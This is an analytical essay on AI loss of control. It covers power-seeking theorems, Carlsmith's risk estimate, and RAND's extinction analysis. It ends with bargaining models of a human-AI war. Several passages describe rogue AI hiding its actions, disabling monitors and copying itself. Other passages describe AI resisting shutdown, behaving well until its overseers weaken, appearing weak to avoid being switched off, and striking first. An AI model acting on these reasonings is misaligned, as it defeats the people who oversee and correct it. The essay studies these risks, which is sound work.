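# Securing humanity's survival and self-rule in a possible conflict with artificial intelligence

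## What would have to be protected, and from what

General-purpose AI systems are programs that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, calculation and programming. Developers increasingly sell them as agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using the internet and other software. Some researchers fear that future systems could pursue aims that conflict with human interests and could defeat human efforts to stop them. Others find this implausible. If it did happen, people could die, or they could survive but lose the power to decide their own future.

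### What losing control means

The danger is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, applies the term to scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly" or impossible. This excludes an agent that deletes the wrong files, because its owner can still easily turn it off. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording is more useful because it also covers cases in which people could regain control, but only with heavy losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on this point. People need a plan for recovering control in those cases, while only work done beforehand can help if recovery is impossible.

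The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On a literal reading, a company that could no longer shut down one model would have lost control of it, even if others could contain the damage within a day. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a scale that helps to sort such cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" scores low on both, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and a "strict" one is severe and lasting.

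None of these definitions explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that come true by themselves do not count, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. A population would lack control if machines met its every need but it could no longer choose its goals, and so would a government whose orders nobody could carry out. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, for example, lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts even though no AI system is deciding the cases.

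Chin and colleagues acknowledge that, under so wide a definition, people have been losing control to some degree for a long time. A government could not use this definition to decide when to cut the power to a data centre. It is more useful for describing what people have to protect, while the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* better describes the emergency.

### Three outcomes

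*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three extreme endpoints that writers often treat as one. Extinction means no human is left alive. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, people may survive, but the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike today's, is permanently lost. Permanent disempowerment means humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but permanently loses its influence over its own future and any realistic means of regaining it. A society that leaves many decisions to machines but can still replace or overrule them has not reached this point.

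Extinction and disempowerment need separate arguments. People live all over the planet in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Evidence that AI could cut off a continent's electricity does not show this. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster, which probably makes it harder to notice while people can still reverse it.

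### Four routes to harm

In a conflict, an AI system works against people's efforts to stop it. It may hide what it is doing, disable the software that monitors it or copy itself to other computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "active loss of control". A system that causes it is a rogue AI.

An accident can do as much damage even if the AI doesn't resist human control. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many agents that automatically compete for energy, or for money in financial markets, and exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. In cases of human misuse, the system may do exactly what its user wants, but the user wants to cause harm. Under gradual dependence, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, even though nothing went wrong at any single moment.

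The routes can overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, which would begin as misuse and continue as conflict. Sienicki and Sienicki also count organisational failure and competition between developers as separate sources of catastrophe, though these seem better treated as conditions that make all four routes more likely. Keeping the routes separate is useful in practice because an automatic cut-out may be enough against an accident, but a system in conflict with its operators may find a way round it.

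Conflict in this sense requires only goal-directed behaviour and the ability to get round obstacles, which are sometimes people. It does not require consciousness or hatred. A chess program defends its king without caring about it, because positions in which the king falls score badly. Staying switched on or gaining access to more computers could similarly help an AI system with almost any task, though that argument needs a full examination of its own. Chin and colleagues point out that a corporation can "want" profit in this functional sense although no corporation has feelings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines capabilities such as deception purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

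A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, which can happen for mundane reasons and without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a place rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. Something similar may happen in products on sale now. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi gives his impression that GPT-6.2 Astra, a new model from the American developer OpenAI, solves extremely hard problems but tends to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward, which may not be what the user meant.

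Uuk and colleagues explain that people might still control a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures, so misalignment does not by itself mean loss of control.

### Stopping a system and stopping a process

To stop an AI system, people have to end every running copy of it and prevent new ones from starting. This may be very hard, but the target is definite. The target is less definite when it is a process, meaning a chain of actions in which the system takes part along with other systems, companies and people. A process can continue when any one of them drops out.

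Suppose a hundred firms let AI agents bid against one another for electricity, and the bidding drains the grid's reserves even though none of the agents is rogue. If an engineer switches off the most aggressive bidder, another soon takes its place. Closing the market for an hour would end the trouble at once, because the agents drive one another through the market. Gruetzemacher treats accidents separately because their harmful dynamics stop when somebody breaks the connection between the systems. He compares the appropriate measures to the automatic halts that American regulators use on stock markets.

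A rogue AI may look for another connection after the first one closes, so people would have to find and disable the system itself. Often, that system would also be running a process people depend on. Switching off a model that runs a payment network, for example, may be technically simple, but it would also stop the payments.

### Why the task is collective

Competition between developers can also undermine protection. A company that guards its own systems well may gain little safety if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies face pressure to loosen limits on what a system can access and what it is allowed to do when those limits add expense or delay.

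States can defeat one another's precautions in much the same way. A government may shut down every data centre in its territory while copies of the same model run abroad. Gruetzemacher expects a rogue system's entrenchment to be a global problem even when the incident begins in one country, so dealing with it would require either coordinating with other states or violating their sovereignty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that as people form stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, some members of the public may also try to remove restrictions on these systems for ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how many would try and whether they would succeed.

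Using the definition of control as setting and achieving goals, Chin and colleagues treat a group as able to hold control only if its members can choose goals together. On that view, if humanity could not agree to switch off a dangerous system, it would already have lost control of the matter, however obedient the system was.

AI developers also know more about their own progress than governments and the public do. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, worked at the developer Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the use of AI in the company's own research. Anthropic then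 removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. Governments and the public therefore have to judge the need for precautions largely on trust. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace before the report came out, but one company can hardly bring that about if its rivals don't slow down.

### From *Erewhon* to the agents of 2026

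The worry about losing control to machines is older than the computer. In 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a novel about a country whose people had destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken by them. The machines in the book never take control, as Gruetzemacher remarks, but the mathematician Alan Turing cited it when he raised that possibility in a piece published after his death. In 1948 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described control as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Turing, Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good among the founding figures of computing who voiced concern about losing control of machines.

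More recently, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the central difficulty is matching a machine's objectives to human values. Regulators and companies have since taken up the subject in their policies. The European code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess, and the developer xAI treats it as one of two major categories of AI risk, the other being malicious use.

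The urgency of the worry depends on the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can still monitor and interrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki write this gap as G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, where C<sub>AI</sub> is the capabilities of AI systems and C<sub>control</sub> is society's combined capacity to understand and restrain them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as they admit, so nobody can calculate G, and a widening gap would not prove that control had failed. There are, however, some measurements of AI capabilities.

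In late 2026, AI agents can finish well-defined jobs that would take a skilled person about a working week. This figure is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press reports that GPT-6 Astra has reached about a week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged sustained autonomous work to be beyond current agents, but that no longer holds for tasks with a checkable answer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to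 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Agents also do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's figures for its own research are also lower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help in October, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from this kind of data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He is probably right about the current level, but OpenAI's two figures were 23% and 13% in March,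 so agents are improving at real work too.

An AI system in a conflict with humans would need more than the ability to work for a long time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. On this evidence, they rate loss of control as "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the studies and is not a probability. Most of the signs of danger come from artificial settings, and the only two studies of replication have conflicting results. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, when agents could handle only much shorter tasks than they can now.

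## Judging whether advanced AI would turn against human interests

An AI agent that can work alone for a week could do great damage if it acted against human interests, but being able to work that long doesn't make it likely to do so. The usual argument for expecting it is that developers build systems that plan, and some of these systems acquire goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more time in operation, so such a system would have a reason to resist people trying to stop it.

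### From planning to power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restricts its argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They use a model of the world to make plans and carry them out. That model is accurate enough to represent what they could do with more power over people. A chess program plans, but its model contains only a board, so the argument does not apply to it.

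Developers have commercial reasons to build systems that plan, because customers do not want to approve every step of a job. Carlsmith's main doubt is whether most jobs need all these properties in one system. A firm might get the same work from many narrow programs, none of which has an overall plan. That seemed more likely in 2021 than it does now that developers sell general-purpose agents.

The second step concerns goals. Developers select a system for how it behaves in training, but they cannot directly set or read its goals. The agent that went to the coin's old place had passed every test until someone moved the coin. More intelligence would not necessarily correct a mistaken goal. Carlsmith points out that if programmers build a system to lose at chess, a smarter version will get better at losing rather than discover that it ought to win, even if it understands exactly what people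 mean by "good".

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The coin agent had a goal that nobody intended, but it only walked to the wrong place and did not seek power.

The link between the two is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. A system that books flights and one that proves theorems have little in common, but both fail if somebody turns them off, and both may do better with more computers. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computing equipment to do it. Carlsmith contrasts this kind of danger with a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup,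 as such a machine might.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the idea is conditional. They do not conclude that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. For example, a system whose task ends in ten minutes gains nothing from a factory that takes a year to build. Training might also stop a system from using the worst methods, such as directly harming people, even if it still seeks power in milder ways.

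The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the fear of AI turning against humans confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to social animals and which machines have no reason to share. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious, but instrumental convergence does not rely on such a drive. An AI's task can itself give the AI a reason to keep running, and mathematics can help show for how many tasks this is true.

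### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of the question. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward function that scores each state. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

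They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure it at a state s, they draw reward functions R at random, work out the highest total V<sub>R</sub> that an agent starting from s could collect under each, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting at s, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

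The theorems then concern how many goals favor avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent must end up either switched off or in one of three rooms, and wants only to reach the end state with the highest score. Any four different scores can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the top score in six of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, whatever the scores are.

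Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, then each goal that favours the smaller side can be paired with its own rearranged version that favours the larger side. So at least half of the rearrangements favour the larger side or rank the two sides as equal, which is what they mean by "most reward functions". It follows that in many environments, optimal policies for maximising average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, if going left means a ghost will immediately kill the player, most reward functions make it best not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

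These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments, and it must see the whole state of its world, which is rare in real tasks. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the proof depends on. The count also gives every rearranged goal equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that rewards without bad side effects may be hard to write. They also construct a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. They don't have a theory of when an agent gains power at other agents' expense, which is what matters most to humanity.

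Later work drops the assumption of optimality. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related theorem by Turner and Tadepalli that covers any decision-maker with a goal that people could change by adjusting a parameter. It also points out that "tends to" still describes the range of possible goals, not any particular agent. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the leading theorems fail to establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. He is right about that, and Turner and colleagues write that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. But the theorems do refute the claim that only a human-like instinct could make a machine avoid shutdown, so developers cannot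 assume that a system will be corrigible.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith gets from a tendency to a probability by splitting the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so that he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
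| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
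| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The third and fifth premises lower it most. On the third, Carlsmith expects a system's goals to be hard to control but thinks ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the end of human self-rule. After a disaster of that size, governments might ban certain systems or reach agreements that had seemed impossible. People have held back from human cloning, and several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents.

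The premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so changing one changes the total in the same proportion. If the third premise has a probability of 10% instead of 40%, the total falls to 1.3%, and at 80% it rises to 10.3%. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the premises produce totals of about 1% and 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but doubling either of the two 40% estimates would bring the total above 10%.

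The method has weaknesses that make its estimate too low. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where the fourth holds, for example, people have already ignored warnings and released dangerous systems, which makes an adequate response to the next failure less likely. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises lowers the product. Six premises at 80% each give only 26%. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he already knew which answer to expect. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. He also warns that the estimate may be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

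Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways, which supports the claim that dangerous behaviour can arise in practice. But according to the article, current models would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control.

### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, rejects this way of calculating. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and doubting each a little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the probability of catastrophe as above 95%. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds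 It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system's goals are. Their main comparison is with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more offspring but produced people who love sweet food and use contraception. Training for helpfulness could similarly produce a system that pursues something only loosely related to helpfulness, and the difference might not show until the system had options it lacked in training. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly every mental task, would then have other uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would win any fight over them. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. They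 conclude that governments must stop the development of such systems everywhere.

A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* shares this view and expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless something changes. The contributor thinks extinction could be more likely than not, either suddenly, as in the book, or through gradual disempowerment.

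The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. As Carlsmith observes, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while developers can test a system and change its training if they dislike the result. That gives them some influence over its goals, though not necessarily enough. The book's argument also assumes that the unintended goals would leave no room at all for people, but goals could be unintended and still leave some.

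Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that everything depends on a single attempt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can use it for important tasks. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with a major one, so a program that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would fail early. They also distinguish intelligence from power and think that familiar measures, such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, can keep people in charge of very capable systems.

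This argument is convincing for a clumsy system, but less so for one that behaves well only because misbehaving would not yet benefit it. Carlsmith describes how a system with long-term goals could have reason to cooperate for years after its release, until some crisis weakened the people able to correct it. Its record in minor jobs would be as spotless as a trustworthy system's. Companies under competitive pressure may also shorten the trial period, and the most careless of them could determine the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where the law or an insurer forces companies to go slowly.

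In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that AI systems could not quickly improve themselves to vastly superhuman levels without implausible growth rates. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and one slow step can hold back all the rest. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is far smaller than the leap Thorstad doubts. If he is right, people will probably see more failures while they can still correct them. That would lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, but not to zero.

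Other critics draw on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI might become far more capable than people and still not attack them. Ethiopian wolves walk among young gelada monkeys without eating them, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Divers swim away from jellyfish because exterminating them would waste effort, and people ignore plankton. On this view, creatures with conflicting aims mostly cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other, and there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Greater capability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also to avoid it or trade with it.

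However, an AI system that its operators can still shut down has a reason to act against them. Divers have no such reason to exterminate jellyfish, which cannot switch people off. Indifference would not protect humans either, because people have wiped out rainforest species without hostility towards them. The critics accept that AI might keep humans roughly as people keep cats, and they do not count this as a catastrophe, but if it lasted it would be permanent disempowerment. The argument does show that attacking has drawbacks, so a powerful AI might prefer a settlement if both sides could trust it.

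### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Carlsmith's fifth premise is about disempowerment, which people could survive. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a scenario that would disprove it. Vermeer summarises the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

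The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every one of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

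The researchers found the clearest counterexample to their hypothesis in climate change. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth too hot for human life. The researchers accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear how an AI would help bring it about, since somebody would have to run an enormous chemical industry for the purpose without anyone noticing.

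An AI would need four things for any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer concludes that it would fail if it lacked even one. The last requirement is a serious obstacle for today's systems. In the disease scenario, power stations and data centres would almost certainly stop as their staff died, long before the AI reached the last survivors.

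The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have weapons built under a false pretext. This argument assumes the loss of control that is in dispute, so it does not show that extinction is any more likely at the outset. But it does show that the obstacles RAND found protect people mainly while they still govern themselves.

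Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain risk, because people care about the benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, better surveillance of disease outbreaks and more research on AI safety. The first three would help against both AI and human attackers.

### What experts believe

In 2023, before today's agents existed, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of their questions, about how likely progress in AI was to lead one day to human extinction or to an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025),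 between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a slightly altered version of the same question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. The same problem may affect surveys of AI safety specialists, who often entered the field because they were worried.

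Individual estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from almost zero to almost 100%. In September 2026, Axios listed 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, around 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts his figure below 0.01%. Hinton calls such figures wild guesses, and they are not strictly comparable, because some of these people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

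For Carlsmith's six premises to yield a risk of 95%, their probabilities would have to average about 99%. For a risk of 0.01%, they would have to average about 22%, or one premise would have to be almost certainly false. Neither Yudkowsky's argument about training nor LeCun's about instincts justifies that much confidence. A risk of several per cent is easier to defend, and it would justify preparing for a conflict even though the conflict would probably never come.

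## Judging whether a conflict could be settled without violence

Parties with conflicting goals usually find a way to avoid fighting. Companies negotiate or go to court, and most disputes between states never become wars, because both sides would lose things in a war that they could have kept. If an advanced AI system had goals that conflict with human interests, it might have the same reason to settle. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses research on wars between states to judge how likely a settlement would be.

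Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate other parties' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal. The AI side would not need a government. Many copies of one system could act together, or AI systems could rebel against the state they work in, as in a civil war.

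### Why a bargain usually exists

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a risky and damaging fight. Suppose humanity and an AI system dispute control of resources, such as computers and energy, with a total value of 1. The winner of a war would take everything. The AI would win with probability 0.3, and the war would do damage worth 0.1 to the AI and 0.2 to humanity.

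The AI can then expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, and humanity can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 is better for both than fighting. If they agree on 0.35, for example, each side gets 0.15 more than it could expect from war.

The width of this range, 0.3, equals what the war would have destroyed. More destructive weapons therefore make the range wider, while each side's chance of winning determines where it lies. In Goldstein's slightly different version, a war destroys a fixed fraction of the stakes whoever wins. If the odds are even and the war destroys 20%, each side can expect 40%, so any split between 40:60 and 60:40 is better for both sides than fighting.

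A settlement in this range need not be fair. Many people would think it outrageous to give a fifth of the disputed resources to a machine with no claim to them, and the offer would make sense only because the machine could fight. The calculation assumes that both sides care only about what they can expect on average. If people would accept a smaller share to avoid gambling with their survival, the range would be wider.

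Fearon calls it the central puzzle about war that wars are costly but still happen. He finds essentially two reasons why rational parties would fight. One is that they may know things about their own strength or determination that the other side does not, and have a reason to lie about them. The other is that they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a bargain but neither can trust the other to keep it. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute turns violent is partly a matter of chance. Goldstein argues that both problems would be worse between humans and AI than between states. If he is right, war between humans and AI would be more likely than war between states, but not certain.

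### When the two sides misjudge their chances

Suppose humanity and an AI could fight over stakes worth 1, with losses from the war of 0.2 for humanity and 0.1 for the AI. People think the AI has a 10% chance of winning, while the AI puts its own chance at 60%. Humanity expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from a war, so it will offer the AI no more than 0.3. The AI expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and will not accept less. No split satisfies both, although peace would leave more to share than war.

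With these costs, the bargaining range disappears only if the two estimates differ by more than 0.3 and each side is too optimistic relative to the other. If both are pessimistic, the range widens. So Goldstein has to show both that an AI's strength is hard to judge and that humans and AI would judge it differently, each in their own favor.

He gives seven reasons for the difficulty. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Developers cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings, and it may act differently in a new environment than in tests. The two sides might fight over networks rather than territory. Biological and chemical weapons may not harm machines, so experience with human enemies would be a poor guide. An AI might make decisions far faster than people can. Finally, no war of this kind has happened, whereas hostile states have often fought each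 other.

Most of these points are correct. METR's time horizon, for example, measures the length of task an agent can complete, which is weak evidence of whether it could seize a power grid. But the AI would face much of the same uncertainty. If both sides concluded that the odds were even, both would still prefer any AI share between 0.4 and 0.7 to fighting. The lack of earlier wars may also matter less than Goldstein suggests, because smaller incidents would probably come first and both sides would learn from them. Unlike a state assessing an enemy, people can also run copies of the system and study how it behaves, though this would help much less if the system could recognise a test and hide what it can do.

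Goldstein gives three reasons why the estimates would differ. The first is that humans and AI may analyse evidence differently. This reason is rather weak, since today's systems learn largely from human writing, and different methods often lead to the same answer. A bigger danger is that the AI might have different evidence, such as knowledge of a security flaw that nobody else has found.

Goldstein's second reason, human overconfidence, is more convincing. People who think of AI as an obedient tool may put its chance of winning at zero and never consider an offer. In the example, they would concede at most 0.2, which an AI with a real chance of 0.3 would only just accept. An AI with a chance of 0.5 would want at least 0.4, so there would be no deal. The same prejudice becomes more dangerous as AI gets stronger. States make this mistake too, and he cites the American-backed landing at the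 Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

The third reason is bluffing. States also bluff, but false claims are harder to expose without a good measure of strength to check them against. Goldstein considers exaggeration and other kinds of misrepresentation, but an AI that people can still switch off has more reason to look weak than strong, because a show of strength would invite a shutdown. If it did look weak, people would underestimate it and offer it too little.

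To reduce these misjudgements, Goldstein recommends better tests of abilities that matter in a war, more research on interpreting AI systems' inner workings, and war games. These are useful even if no war is coming. But they help preserve peace only if the AI's own estimate is also roughly right, so people might have to show it some of their defences, which would itself be risky.

### When the AI is getting stronger

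Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if one of them is gaining strength. Suppose the dispute lasts ten periods, with stakes of 1 in each, and a war in the first period decides who controls all ten. Assume the costs of war recur in every period, as they might if the fighting did lasting damage to power stations and factories. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period, but if there is no war then, it rises to 0.8 and stays there.

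If humanity fights at once, it can expect 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5. If it waits, it can get at most the whole stakes, or 1, in the first period. After that, the AI can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period from a war and will accept nothing less, so humanity can get at most 0.3 in each of the nine remaining periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 to humanity, which is less than 5, so a preventive war becomes rational.

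Both sides would do better to split every period's stakes 60:40 than to fight a war at the start. Humanity would get 6 instead of 5, and the AI 4 instead of 2. The AI would willingly promise in the first period never to ask for more than 0.4. But once its chance of winning had risen, it could get more by threatening to fight, and nobody could make it keep the promise. Humanity can foresee this, so it attacks. The AI can foresee the attack, which gives it a reason to strike first.

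In the example, humanity would have an even stronger reason to attack if the losses from war did not recur. With one-time losses of 0.2 for humanity and 0.1 for the AI, fighting immediately would be worth 6.8 to humanity, and peace would be worth at most 2.9.

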